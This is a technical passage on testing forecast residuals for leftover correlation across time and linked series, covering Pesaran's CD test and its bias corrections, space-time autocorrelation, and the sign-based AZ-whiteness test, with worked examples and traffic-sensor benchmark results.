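Pesaran acknowledged this weakness but doubted that it matters much in practice. He argued that if the effects of common shocks averaged out, averages over all the series would be almost perfectly correlated, which is rare in economic data. This argument applies more to raw data than to forecast errors. For example, a forecaster may predict the citywide rise and fall of traffic well and still miss shifts from one road to another.

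CD can also miss correlation that is confined to neighbours, because it spreads the evidence over all the pairs. If the series have a natural order, such as sensors along a road, Pesaran's local version uses only pairs up to p places apart. For p = 1 it is

$$CD(1)=\sqrt{\frac{T}{N-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}r_{i,i+1}.$$

Suppose that 207 sensors in a line each have a correlation of 0.05 with adjacent sensors and none with the others. Over 100 steps, CD averages about 0.7 and would usually not reject, while CD(1), which uses only adjacent pairs, averages about 7.2. This gain comes entirely from knowing the order of the sensors. The LM test squares the correlations, which prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but the few correlated pairs are still diluted by the many uncorrelated ones.

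### Testing what is left after a common shock

Subtracting the average residual over all sensors at each time step makes the CD test reject even when no correlation is left, as Juodis and Reese (2018) show in *The Incidental Parameters Problem in Testing for Remaining Cross-section Correlation*. An analyst might subtract this average to remove a known city-wide effect, such as rain slowing traffic, before testing for anything else. Economists call such averages time effects and often apply the CD test after removing them.

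After the subtraction, the residuals at each step add up to zero. Squaring that sum gives

$$0=\Big(\sum_i e_{i,t}\Big)^2=\sum_i e_{i,t}^2+2\sum_{i<j}e_{i,t}\,e_{j,t},$$

so the products between different series must have a negative total. If all the series have the same variance, their average correlation is about −1/(N − 1), which is also the expected value of Moran's I. That is tiny for a large network, but CD multiplies the average by $\sqrt{TN(N-1)/2}$. The result is close to $-\sqrt{T/2}$, or −10 after 200 steps, no matter how many series there are.

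Simulations by Juodis and Reese are consistent with this. With 200 series and 200 time steps, CD averaged between −9.06 and −10.00, depending on how much the error variances differed between series. The same bias appeared when they used a method called common correlated effects to remove shared shocks that affect some series more than others.

Worse, the CD statistic hardly responded to real correlation. In one set-up, it averaged −9.63 when the model had removed every common shock and −9.74 when it had missed some. In another set-up with missed shocks, where some series reacted far more strongly than others and also had noisier errors, it averaged −0.66. Some researchers had chosen the model with CD closest to zero, and in that case they would have chosen a model with correlation left over.

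Juodis and Reese propose multiplying each series by +1 or −1, chosen at random and kept for the whole record. The negative correlations that the subtraction created then receive mixed signs and average out. With 200 series, this weighted test rejected between 4.3% and 6.2% of the time when no correlation was left after the subtraction. But the random signs also mix the signs of real correlations. In the first set-up, the weighted test detected the missed shocks only 12% of the time with 25 steps and 50% with 200 steps.

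To recover power, they add the absolute values of all correlations above a cut-off:

$$CD_{W+}=CD_W+\sum_{i<j}|r_{ij}|\;\mathbf 1\!\left\{|r_{ij}|>2\sqrt{\ln N/T}\right\},$$

where $CD_W$ is the weighted statistic and the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This raised detection to nearly 100% with 50 steps or more, though it made no difference with 25.

The cut-off is a drawback for forecasters of linked series. With 207 sensors and 2,000 steps, it is about 0.10, so if every two neighbours had a correlation of 0.05, the test would leave out most of those pairs. Pesaran and Xie (2021), in *A Bias-Corrected CD Test for Error Cross-Sectional Dependence in Panel Data Models*, found that the enhanced test had low power against spatial correlation. The test also rejected too often when errors were not normal and there were many more series than steps.

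Pesaran and Xie instead estimate the bias of CD from the strength of the common shocks in each series and the error variances, and subtract it. The corrected statistic, CD*, is approximately standard normal when both the number of series and the number of steps are large. The analyst must remove at least as many common shocks as there really are. In simulations, CD* kept close to its nominal size and had much better power against spatial correlation than the enhanced test. Applied to changes in US house prices, it detected significant correlation beyond the common shocks. Pesaran and Xie also show that the ordinary CD test remains valid when the common shocks are weak, meaning they affect few series or affect most of them only slightly.

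This bias arises when an analyst removes the common shock after the forecasts are made. A one-step forecaster does not create it by itself, because it can't subtract an average that includes readings not yet available at the time of the forecast.

### Crossing spatial lags with time lags

All the tests so far in this section compare residuals from the same step. The space-time autocorrelation function adds the time lag h. It also has a spatial lag l, where l = 0 stands for the series itself, l = 1 for its neighbours, l = 2 for the next ring of neighbours, and so on. Each spatial lag has its own weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, usually with rows that add up to 1. Write $\bar e^{(l)}_{i,t}=\sum_j w^{(l)}_{ij}e_{j,t}$ for the weighted average residual of the neighbours of series i at spatial lag l. For residuals with mean zero, the function is

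$$\rho_l(h)=\frac{\operatorname{average}\left(\bar e^{(l)}_{i,t-h}\;e_{i,t}\right)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{average}\left((\bar e^{(l)}_{i,t})^2\right)\operatorname{average}\left(e_{i,t}^2\right)}},$$

where the averages run over all series and time steps. $\rho_0(1)$ measures serial correlation, $\rho_1(0)$ measures same-time correlation between neighbours, and $\rho_1(1)$ measures correlation with the neighbours' previous residuals.

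Take sensors around a one-way ring road. In the first case, a shower slows the whole road at once and accounts for half of the variance of every residual. In the second, trouble moves along the road, and each sensor's residual is half of the previous residual upstream plus fresh independent noise:

$$e_{i,t}=\tfrac12\,e_{i-1,t-1}+w_{i,t}.$$

| Cause and choice of neighbours | $\rho_0(1)$ | $\rho_1(0)$ | $\rho_1(1)$ |
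|---|---|---|---|
| Shower, both adjacent sensors | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Moving jam, both adjacent sensors | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Moving jam, upstream sensor only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Moving jam, downstream sensor only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moran's I (without the subtraction), CD and LM would each detect the shower but miss the moving jam. Only the jam offers a direct way to improve a point forecast, because the upstream residual from step t − 1 is the only one known when the forecast is made. Adding half of that residual to the forecast would cut the error variance by 25%.

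The last three rows describe the same residuals, and they show that the direction of a link can matter as much as its weight when testing for lagged correlation. Averaging over both neighbours mixes the useful upstream residual with an irrelevant one, and a correction based on that average would cut the error variance by only 12.5%. Linking each sensor only to the one downstream would reveal no lagged correlation.

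$\rho_1(1)$ can be nonzero even when the neighbours hold no extra information. Suppose each residual is half of its own previous value plus a new shock, and the shocks at two neighbouring sensors have a same-time correlation of 0.6. Each sensor's residual then has a correlation of 0.3 with the other's previous residual, but only because both are correlated with the sensor's own previous residual. Once the forecaster corrects for a sensor's own previous residual, the neighbour's adds no information. The space-time partial autocorrelation function removes such indirect effects by accounting for shorter lags first. Cheysson warns in *Package {starma}*, a manual for software that computes both functions, that the partial version can mislead if the analyst includes too few spatial lags.

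The threshold also depends on same-time correlation. If the residuals are white in time and space, chance values of $\rho_l(h)$ at non-zero time lags have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{NT}$. Same-time correlation increases this standard deviation because the N series no longer provide N independent pieces of evidence. With 100 sensors on the ring road, the shower in the first row would make the standard deviation of $\rho_1(1)$ almost six times as large, so an analyst who used $1/\sqrt{NT}$ would often mistake the shower for a moving jam.

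Pfeifer and Deutsch (1980), in *Identification and Interpretation of First Order Space-Time ARMA Models*, describe how the size and shape of a network change the function even when the model stays the same. Along a road, for example, the sensors at each end have one neighbour instead of two, so their neighbourhood averages are noisier.

Some functions of spatial and time lags combine different kinds of correlation. Nason, Salnikov and Cortina-Borja (2023), in *New tools for network time series with an application to COVID-19 hospitalisations*, define a network autocorrelation function that adds each series' correlation with its own past to its correlation with its neighbours' past. They designed it to help choose the lags and neighbours in a forecasting model, and applied it to the number of patients on ventilators at 140 hospital trusts. The sum is ambiguous for diagnosing residuals because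 either kind of correlation can make it nonzero. For example, if five independent sensors in a ring each have a serial correlation of 0.5, the function equals 0.25 at time lag 1 for both first and second neighbours.

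## How does the AZ-whiteness test examine time and space together?

The space-time autocorrelation function covers correlation over time and between series, but gives a separate number for each combination of lags. The AZ-whiteness test (Zambon and Alippi, 2022) combines both kinds of correlation in one statistic. It uses only the signs of the residuals and compares only residuals that are close in time or on a graph.

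### Counting sign changes

The idea goes back to Geary, who tested the residuals of a regression by counting how often successive residuals change sign. If the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each successive pair has an even chance of a sign change, so the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. Too few changes suggest positive serial correlation, and too many suggest negative.

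For example, 40 residuals form 39 successive pairs, so we expect about 19.5 sign changes. If only 12 occur, the other 27 pairs have matching signs. The difference is 27 − 12 = 15, and dividing it by √39 gives 2.40, which is beyond ±1.96, the 5% threshold for a standard normal variable.

*Relative Efficiency of Count of Sign Changes for Assessing Residual Autoregression* (Geary, 1970) compared a test based on the number of sign changes in the residuals with the Durbin-Watson test, using 100 random samples of size 40, and found it nearly as efficient. Decisions based on this count also closely matched those from the runs test, which counts unbroken stretches of positive or negative residuals.

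### Stacking copies of the graph

Geary compared each residual with the ones just before and after it in the same series. Zambon and Alippi also compare it with the residuals of neighbouring series. Their test works as follows:

1. Make one copy of the graph for each time step, so that every residual has its own node. The links within a copy join neighbouring series at the same step, and these are the spatial pairs.
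2. Link each series to itself at the next step. These are the temporal pairs.
3. Multiply the two residuals on each link and keep only the sign of the product, which is +1 if the residuals have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs.
4. Multiply each sign by the weight of its link and add up the results.
5. Divide by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

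In a formula, the statistic is

$$C=\frac{\sum_{\{a,b\}}w_{ab}\,\operatorname{sgn}(e_a e_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{\{a,b\}}w_{ab}^2}},$$

where a and b are nodes of the stacked graph, each standing for one series at one time step, and the sums run over all links. The test rejects whiteness at the 5% level when C is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A large positive value means that linked residuals agree in sign too often.

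The spatial weights can reflect distance or the strength of a connection, or they can all be 1. There are usually more spatial pairs than temporal ones, so Zambon and Alippi give every temporal pair the same weight, chosen to make the two sums of squared weights equal. A parameter λ can shift the balance between the two groups of pairs. The statistic C0 uses only temporal pairs, C1 uses only spatial pairs, and C½ gives the two groups equal weight.

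### A worked example

Suppose that three sensors stand in a line along a road, with sensor 2 in the middle, and that their residuals over three time steps have these signs:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | + | + | − |
| Sensor 2 | + | + | + |
| Sensor 3 | − | − | − |

Suppose every weight is 1. There are two spatial pairs at each of the three steps, so six in all. The residuals at sensors 1 and 2 have the same sign at the first two steps and opposite signs at the third, while those at sensors 2 and 3 always have opposite signs. Two pairs therefore contribute +1 each and four contribute −1 each, so the spatial sum is 2 − 4 = −2.

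There are also six temporal pairs. Sensor 1 keeps its sign once and changes it once, and the other two sensors never change sign. The temporal sum is 5 − 1 = 4. The three statistics are

$$C_0=\frac{4}{\sqrt6}\approx1.63,\qquad C_1=\frac{-2}{\sqrt6}\approx-0.82,\qquad C_{1/2}=\frac{4-2}{\sqrt{12}}\approx0.58 .$$

None of them is beyond ±1.96. The normal approximation gives C0 a p-value of 0.10, but six pairs are too few for it to be accurate. The exact p-value is the chance that at least five of six fair coin tosses land the same way, which is 14/64, or 0.22.

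### What the theorem assumes

Zambon and Alippi's theorem states that C approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of links grows, under three assumptions:

- All the residuals are independent of one another.
- Each residual is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its median is zero.
- The weights are positive and bounded, and the sum of their squares grows without limit.

The first assumption covers residuals of different series at the same step. Hosking's test allows these to be correlated, but the AZ-whiteness test treats such correlation as a departure from the null hypothesis, so even the best possible forecaster can fail it. Using only the temporal pairs does not remove the assumption. If the residuals of all N series had the same sign as one another at each step, the N temporal pairs between two steps would be identical, and the standard deviation of C0 would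 be √N instead of 1.

The residuals do not need to have the same distribution. They can be larger at one sensor than at another, or larger at rush hour than at night. When each residual is a single number, C depends only on the signs, so only the signs need to be independent. The test therefore still works if large errors come in clusters, as long as their signs remain unpredictable. Several tests in earlier sections lack this advantage.

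The zero-median assumption matters more in long records. If every residual is positive with probability 0.6, two independent residuals agree in sign with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the average sign of their product is 0.04 instead of 0. With 2,401 pairs of equal weight, this raises the average of C to 49 × 0.04 = 1.96, even though the residuals are independent. Training on squared error can easily leave such residuals when the data are skewed, because it fits the mean rather than the median.

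Subtracting the median before the test solves the problem without changing any correlation. Torch Spatiotemporal, a software library that includes the test, does this only on request, and it subtracts a single median computed over all series. This does not help if the forecasts are usually too high at some sensors and too low at others.

The assumption about weights rules out cases where a few links dominate the sum. Suppose there are ten links, one with weight 1 and nine with weight 0.1. Even if all ten signs agree, C is only 1.9/√1.09 = 1.82, and the test cannot reject whiteness. With equal weights, C would be 3.16.

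### Pairs that share a residual

Most residuals belong to several pairs, but the signs of two pairs that share a residual are still independent. In the road example, sensor 2 belongs to a pair with sensor 1 and a pair with sensor 3. Whatever sign sensor 2 has, sensors 1 and 3 are each equally likely to agree or disagree with it, and all four combinations of agreement and disagreement have probability 1/4.

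This argument depends on the zero median. If each residual is positive with probability 0.6 and sensors 1 and 2 agree, both are more likely to be positive, so the chance that sensors 2 and 3 agree rises from 0.52 to 0.54.

Zambon and Alippi prove that any two signs are independent, and then treat all the signs as jointly independent. Joint independence fails when the graph contains closed loops. In a stacked graph, two neighbouring sensors and their copies at the next time step form a loop of four links. Each residual appears twice in the product of the four signs around the loop, so the product is always +1, and any three signs determine the fourth.

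The average and variance of C are still exactly 0 and 1, because they depend only on two signs at a time, but its distribution may not be normal. Bhattacharya, Diaconis and Mukherjee (2013), in *Universal Limit Theorems in Graph Coloring Problems With Connections to Extremal Combinatorics*, coloured the nodes of a graph at random and counted the links whose two ends had the same colour. With two equally likely colours, one for positive residuals and one for negative, the standardised count is C with equal weights. As the number of links grows, its distribution becomes normal if and only if the number of four-link loops is small compared with the square of the number of links. Athreya, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Third and Fourth Moment Phenomena for Monochromatic Edges*, restate this condition and extend the analysis to unequal probabilities.

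The AZ-whiteness theorem does not include this condition, and some graphs violate it. If every series is a neighbour of every other and there is only one time step, C approaches

$$\frac{\chi^2_1-1}{\sqrt2},$$

where $\chi^2_1$ is the square of a standard normal variable. This can never fall below about −0.71, so the test cannot reject because of too many disagreements. For independent residuals, a nominal 5% test happens to reject 5.2% of the time, but a nominal 1% test rejects 3.1% of the time. Graphs with few links can fail too. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of two hubs that are both linked to the same n nodes. Half of the time the hubs have opposite signs and C is exactly 0. Otherwise its variance is 2, and overall a nominal 5% test rejects about 8.3% of the time.

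The problem disappears when the graph is fixed and the record is long, because doubling the number of time steps roughly doubles the number of four-link loops but quadruples the square of the number of links. The missing condition therefore matters mainly when an analyst tests only one or a few time steps.

### The cost of using signs

Discarding the size of the residuals also discards information. For normally distributed residuals, the loss follows from a geometric argument. Let X be one residual, with variance 1, and write its partner as $\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where ρ is their correlation and Z is independent normal noise with variance 1. The point (X, Z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The first residual is positive on one side of a line through the origin, and its partner is positive on one side of another such line. The angle between the two lines is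 arccos ρ, and the signs differ only in the two wedges between them. The probability of different signs is therefore arccos(ρ)/π, and the average sign of the product is

$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\rho=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho .$$

For a correlation of 0.1, this is 0.064. Zambon and Alippi's statistic with equal weights then averages 0.064 times the square root of the number of pairs, so it needs about 945 pairs for its average to reach 1.96. A similar statistic that added up the products themselves, scaled to variance 1, would need only 384. At these sample sizes, each test rejects about half the time.

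| Correlation | Average sign | Pairs needed with signs | Pairs needed with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 3,788 | 1,537 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 945 | 384 |
| 0.3 | 0.194 | 102 | 43 |

When normal residuals are only weakly correlated, a test based on their signs needs about 2.5 times as many pairs as one based on their values, so Geary's finding that the two are almost equally efficient does not apply.

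The loss from using signs instead of products depends on the shape of the residuals' distribution. Suppose each residual is ρ times its partner plus independent noise, with ρ small and the noise symmetric. The average sign of a pair's product is about $2f(0)\,\mathbb{E}|e|\,\rho$, where f(0) is the probability density of the residuals at zero. The coefficient of ρ is 0.64 for the normal distribution but 1 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A test based on signs therefore needs no more pairs than one based on products to detect weak correlation in Laplace residuals.

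Using signs also limits the influence of extreme values. In Hallin and Liu's simulation, four shocks made Hosking's test reject a correct model, but those shocks could affect at most five of the 999 temporal pairs in each series.

### Size and power in simulations

Zambon and Alippi checked the test on artificial residuals for a small network. They drew independent noise from six distributions, some skewed or with two peaks, and shifted each to have a median of zero. At a nominal significance level of 5%, the test rejected whiteness in about 5% of the 1,000 repetitions for each setting, whatever the distribution.

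The simulations created correlation by adding to each residual a multiple of its own previous noise and a multiple of its neighbours' current noise. The test detected correlation more often when the correlation was stronger or the record longer, but the detection rate also depended on the noise distribution. An earlier set of simulations used 100 repetitions and set both multiples to 0.01. With 1,000 time steps, the test detected this correlation 95% of the time in normal noise and 31% of the time in a mixture of two skewed distributions.

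The same set of simulations also shows the benefit of knowing the graph. Zambon and Alippi left out the correlation over time and compared a test on neighbouring pairs with a test on every pair of series at the same step. A value of c = 0.01 gives neighbours a correlation of about 0.02. For normal noise, the detection rates were

| c | Time steps | Neighbouring pairs | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
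| 0.01 | 100 | 29% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.04 | 10 | 33% | 24% |
| 0.04 | 100 | 99% | 92% |

With 100 repetitions, each rate is uncertain by several percentage points, but the test on neighbouring pairs did better in every row. Pairs of distant series had little or no correlation, so including them mostly added noise. Like Moran's I, the test on neighbouring pairs can still miss correlation between series that the graph does not link, even though the null hypothesis covers every pair.

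### Residuals with several components

A residual can also be a vector, such as when a model forecasts both speed and traffic volume, or several future steps at once. The test then replaces the product of two residuals with their scalar product, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. Its sign shows whether the two vectors point in broadly similar or opposite directions.

This can make the test much more powerful. In the first row of the table, the detection rate on neighbouring pairs rose from 29% to 85% when each residual had eight components. If two normal residual vectors have eight independent components, each correlated at 0.1 with its counterpart, the average statistic reaches 1.96 with about 80 pairs, compared with 945 when each residual is a single number.

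However, the zero-median assumption becomes stricter. Every flat boundary through the origin must have half the probability on each side, and subtracting each component's median does not guarantee this. Zambon and Alippi give a counterexample with two independent components, each equally likely to be drawn uniformly from between −4 and 0 or from between 0 and 1. Both have a median of zero, but their sum is positive only 31% of the time.

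The proposed remedy is to test each component separately and then combine the results. Torch Spatiotemporal does this by default, summing the statistics of the F components and dividing by √F. The combined statistic has variance 1 only if the component statistics are uncorrelated, which is unlikely when the components are forecasts of successive future steps. In the extreme case where the errors at 12 horizons always had the same sign, the combined statistic would have a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5, and the test would reject white noise far too often.

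### Missing readings and running time

If a sensor fails for an hour, the stacked graph omits the nodes for the missing residuals, along with their links. The test uses the remaining links without any other adjustment. The graph can also change from step to step, for example, when a city adds sensors.

Zambon and Alippi later tested this on artificial residuals for 60 series and 400 steps, with correlation in only part of the table. C0 was 16.2 and C1 was 16.1 with complete data, compared with 14.7 and 14.8 on similar data with about 20% of the readings missing. This drop is close to what would be expected, because C grows with the square root of the number of links, and √0.8 × 16.2 is 14.5. The missing readings formed blocks, so most of the remaining residuals kept all their links. If the same number of gaps had been scattered at random, only about 64% of the links would have survived, and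 the statistics would have fallen to around 13.

The test's running time is proportional to the number of links. With 207 sensors, eight neighbours per sensor and 2,000 time steps, the graph has about 1.7 million spatial links and 0.4 million temporal ones. Comparing every residual with every other would take about 86 billion products. The test also does not require inverting $\hat\Gamma(0)$, so it can handle more series than time steps.

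### Pairs that the default graph leaves out

The default graph links each residual to its neighbours' residuals at the same step and to its own series one step earlier and later. It does not link a residual to a neighbour's earlier residual. The test therefore misses the correlation in the example from the first section, in which half of sensor A's residual reappears at sensor B five minutes later. Neither the spatial nor the temporal pairs are correlated, so C averages zero however long the record is. The default graph also omits longer lags, such as the same hour on the previous day.

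An analyst can add the missing links by connecting each node to all nodes within K links of it, as Zambon and Alippi suggest. On the stacked graph, A at 08:00 is two links from B at 08:05, through B at 08:00, so K = 2 connects them. It also connects neighbours of neighbours and residuals two time steps apart, which can dilute the evidence.

For sensors along a one-way road, K = 2 gives about six pairs per residual instead of two. Suppose the residuals are normal, and each equals half the residual at the next sensor upstream one step earlier, plus independent noise. Only one of the six pairs is correlated, with an average sign of 1/3. If all six have equal weight, the average of C reaches 1.96 at about 207 residuals. If the graph only links each sensor to the next one downstream at the following step, the average reaches 1.96 at about 35.

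Torch Spatiotemporal creates the temporal links and accepts only spatial links from the user, so it has no direct option for such pairs. But the test works on any graph, so the analyst can build the stacked graph by hand and enter it as a single time step. This method can also link each hourly residual to the one 24 steps earlier.

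## How does weighting time against space change what a failed test means?

The AZ-whiteness statistic is a weighted combination of a sum over temporal pairs and a sum over spatial pairs. The weights determine which correlations the joint statistic C½ can detect, and a correlation over time can cancel one between neighbours. Looking at C0 and C1 separately avoids this cancellation, but a rejection by either can have several causes, including a shock that reaches neighbours at the same moment, which is not a flaw in the forecaster.

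### Why temporal pairs get extra weight

Each series has one link to its own next step but usually several links to neighbours. *How Much Graph Is Too Much?* (Maru, Han and Mamidala, 2026) uses a version of the road graph for MetrLA, the Los Angeles data, that has 1,515 links for 207 sensors, or about seven per sensor. The ratio of spatial to temporal links is roughly the average number of neighbours, or half that if each two-way link counts once.

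Suppose there are k spatial links for every temporal one, and all have weight 1. A test that simply pools them has the statistic

$$C=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,C_1+C_0}{\sqrt{k+1}} .$$

With k = 7, the pooled statistic is 0.94 C1 + 0.35 C0. If C0 = 4 and C1 = 0, it is only 1.41, and the test misses a clear correlation over time.

Zambon and Alippi therefore give every temporal link the weight

$$w_{\text{tm}}=\sqrt{\frac{W_{\text{sp}}}{|E_{\text{tm}}|}},$$

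where $W_{\text{sp}}$ is the sum of the squared weights of all spatial links and $|E_{\text{tm}}|$ is the number of temporal links. In the example the weight is √7, or about 2.65. The two sums then have the same variance when the residuals are white, and the joint statistic rises to 4/√2 = 2.83, which is a rejection.

This weighting balances the chance variation in the two sums, but not their response to real correlation. If temporal and spatial pairs are equally correlated and all spatial weights are 1, C1 is still about √k times as large as C0 because it sums k times as many pairs. Zambon and Alippi (2026) suggest comparing the absolute values of C0 and C1 to see whether the temporal or the spatial part of a model has more room for improvement. With seven spatial links per temporal one, the absolute value of C1 would have to be more than 2.65 times that of C0 to indicate that correlation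 is stronger between neighbours than over time.

### What λ does

The parameter λ multiplies the spatial sum, and 1 − λ multiplies the temporal sum. Writing $\tilde C_{\text{sp}}$ and $\tilde C_{\text{tm}}$ for the two weighted sums of signs, and $W_{\text{tm}}$ for the sum of the squared temporal weights, the statistic is

$$C_\lambda=\frac{\lambda\,\tilde C_{\text{sp}}+(1-\lambda)\,\tilde C_{\text{tm}}}{\sqrt{\lambda^2W_{\text{sp}}+(1-\lambda)^2W_{\text{tm}}}} .$$

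The balancing weight makes $W_{\text{tm}}$ equal to $W_{\text{sp}}$. Call their common value W. Then $\tilde C_{\text{sp}}=\sqrt W\,C_1$ and $\tilde C_{\text{tm}}=\sqrt W\,C_0$, so √W cancels:

$$C_\lambda=\frac{\lambda C_1+(1-\lambda)C_0}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2}},\qquad C_{1/2}=\frac{C_0+C_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Published results fit this formula. For the Graph WaveNet network on MetrLA, Zambon and Alippi report C0 = −6.5 and C1 = 236.5. The formula then gives C½ = 162.6, which matches their reported value. For the artificial residuals in their 2026 paper, the values 16.2 and 16.1 give 22.8, which differs from the published 22.9 only because of rounding.

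The joint statistic therefore adds no information beyond C0 and C1, but it gains power when both have the same sign. If C0 and C1 are both 1.5, neither is significant alone, but C½ is 2.12, which is significant.

Intermediate values of λ can give very different results for the same residuals:

| Forecaster and data | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGN, GPVAR | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
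| Plain recurrent network, GPVAR-L | 10.8 | 7.1 | 0.5 | −6.2 | −10.1 |
| Graph WaveNet, MetrLA | −6.5 | 68.6 | 162.6 | 222.3 | 236.5 |

The columns for 0.25 and 0.75 come from the formula, and the others are published values. An analyst who chose λ after seeing the results could make either of the first two forecasters pass or fail. Zambon and Alippi recommend using only 0, ½ and 1 unless there is a specific reason for another value. Torch Spatiotemporal uses ½ by default, so a user who wants C0 and C1 has to run the test two more times.

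### Dilution

The first row of the table shows a correlation over time that the joint test does not detect. GPVAR is an artificial data set in which each reading depends on recent readings at the same node and at nearby nodes, plus independent noise. GatedGN, a graph network that Zambon and Alippi trained on GPVAR in 2022, had C0 = 2.7 (p = 0.006) and C1 = −0.8 (p = 0.41), and its joint statistic was 1.3 (p = 0.17).

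Most of the drop comes from the division by √2, since C½ would have been 1.9 even if C1 had been exactly zero. When only one kind of pair is correlated, the other adds noise, and the statistic for the correlated pairs has to exceed 2.77 instead of 1.96 for the joint test to reject. If C0 averages 2.8 and C1 averages zero, the temporal test has a power of about 80% and the joint test about 51%. The joint test would need twice as many time steps to reach the same power.

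This failure is not strong evidence against GatedGN, whose mean absolute error was 0.321, compared with 0.319 for the optimal predictor. Zambon and Alippi also ran three tests on each of four trained networks, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, would require each p-value to be below 0.0042. After they subtracted the median from the residuals, the p-value for this test rose to about 0.015. The example shows how dilution works, but the correlation could be due to chance.

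### Cancellation

The second row is more serious, because the forecaster was poor and the joint test still passed it. The data come from a variant of GPVAR, introduced in *Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2023), with the rule

$$x_{i,t+1}=a_i\tanh(H_{i,t})+b_i\tanh(x_{i,t-1})+\eta_{i,t}.$$

Here $H_{i,t}$ is a mixture of recent readings from series i and its neighbours, tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\eta_{i,t}$ is independent noise. In the GPVAR-G version, every series has the coefficients $a_i=b_i=0.5$. In GPVAR-L, each series has its own coefficients, drawn at random between −2 and 2.

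Cini and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network on GPVAR-L. The network forecast each series from its own past, using the same parameters for every series. Over five runs, C0 averaged 10.8 and C1 averaged −10.1, both far beyond ±1.96, but C½ averaged 0.5. The mean absolute error was 0.544, 70% above the optimum of 0.319.

Successive residuals of the same series had the same sign too often, and residuals of neighbours had opposite signs too often. The random coefficients probably explain the opposite signs. Two neighbours receive similar values of H, but if their coefficients $a_i$ and $a_j$ have opposite signs, those values push one series up and the other down. A network that ignores neighbours misses both movements, so its errors have opposite signs. Where the coefficients have the same sign, the errors do too. The two kinds of link partly cancel within C1, so −10.1 probably understates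 the correlation. Cini and colleagues also note that the local coefficients make spatial correlation harder to detect in these data.

Giving the network separate parameters for each series didn't remove the problem. With these parameters, C0 was 6.1 and C1 was −7.7. C½ averaged −1.1, still within the thresholds, although the error was 44% above the optimum.

For any λ between 0 and 1, some pairs of C0 and C1 with opposite signs cancel, so changing λ only changes which pairs the test misses. Squaring C0 and C1 before adding them prevents this cancellation. For white residuals and a long record, C0 and C1 are nearly independent, so $C_0^2+C_1^2$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, whose 5% threshold is 5.99. The sum is 219 for the plain network's averages and 7.9 for GatedGN's statistics in the dilution example, both above the threshold.

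### The traffic results

The test statistics are much larger on real traffic data. In their 2022 experiments, Zambon and Alippi forecast one five-minute step ahead on MetrLA and PemsBay, which covers 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. They compared a recurrent network that takes all the sensors as one long input (FCRNN) with three graph networks that pass information between sensors.

| Data and model | Mean absolute error | C0 | C1 | C½ |
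|---|---|---|---|---|
| PemsBay, FCRNN | 2.016 | 1035.1 | 531.0 | 1107.4 |
| PemsBay, Graph WaveNet | 0.841 | 7.1 | 590.7 | 422.7 |
| PemsBay, GatedGN | 0.838 | 25.2 | 617.7 | 454.6 |
| PemsBay, DCRNN | 0.845 | 14.2 | 598.1 | 433.0 |
| MetrLA, FCRNN | 2.842 | 238.5 | 348.8 | 415.3 |
| MetrLA, Graph WaveNet | 2.115 | −6.5 | 236.5 | 162.6 |
| MetrLA, GatedGN | 2.151 | 2.2 | 280.7 | 200.1 |
| MetrLA, DCRNN | 2.141 | 6.7 | 244.1 | 177.4 |

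All eight joint tests reject whiteness, but for different reasons. FCRNN leaves strong correlation in both time and space. The graph networks leave far less correlation over time, and nearly all of their joint statistic comes from correlation between neighbours. Subtracting the median from the residuals hardly changed the results, so a shifted median does not explain them.

In the first preprint of the paper, from April 2022, Zambon and Alippi misread one of these rows. They reported only p-values, which for GatedGN on MetrLA were 0.021 on temporal pairs and less than 0.001 on spatial pairs. They took the larger p-value as a sign that the temporal correlation was higher. But a larger p-value means weaker evidence of correlation, and the test statistics were 2.2 on temporal pairs and 280.7 on spatial pairs. The published version includes the statistics and correctly describes the temporal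 correlation as lower.

The table also shows that a more accurate forecaster can have a higher C1. On PemsBay, the graph networks have less than half the error of FCRNN but a higher C1. To see how this can happen, suppose the unavoidable part of each error has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, and the avoidable part has variance 3 and no such correlation. Neighbours' errors then have a correlation of 0.5/4 = 0.125. A better model that removes the avoidable part cuts the error variance by three quarters and raises the correlation to 0.5. For normal errors, C1 would become about four times as large.

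Large values of C1 also make C0 harder to judge, because same-time correlation increases the chance variation in C0. If the residuals are independent over time and have a median of zero, the variance of C0 is

$$\operatorname{var}(C_0)=1+\frac1N\sum_{i\neq j}s_{ij}^2,$$

where N is the number of series and $s_{ij}$ is the average sign of the product of residuals i and j at the same step. With 325 sensors and an average sign of 0.2 for every pair, the standard deviation of C0 is 3.7 instead of 1. Graph WaveNet's 7.1 on PemsBay would then be only 1.9 standard deviations from zero. The true values of $s_{ij}$ are unknown, so this is only an illustration. An analyst who has the residuals can avoid the problem by adding up the temporal signs at each step and estimating the spread of those totals from the data.

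### What a temporal failure can mean

A forecaster can leave correlation over time because its input window is too short. For example, if a series follows $y_t=0.5\,y_{t-1}+0.3\,y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$ with independent shocks, the best forecast from the last reading alone is 0.71 times that reading, and its residuals have a lag-1 correlation of −0.21. A window of two readings removes this correlation.

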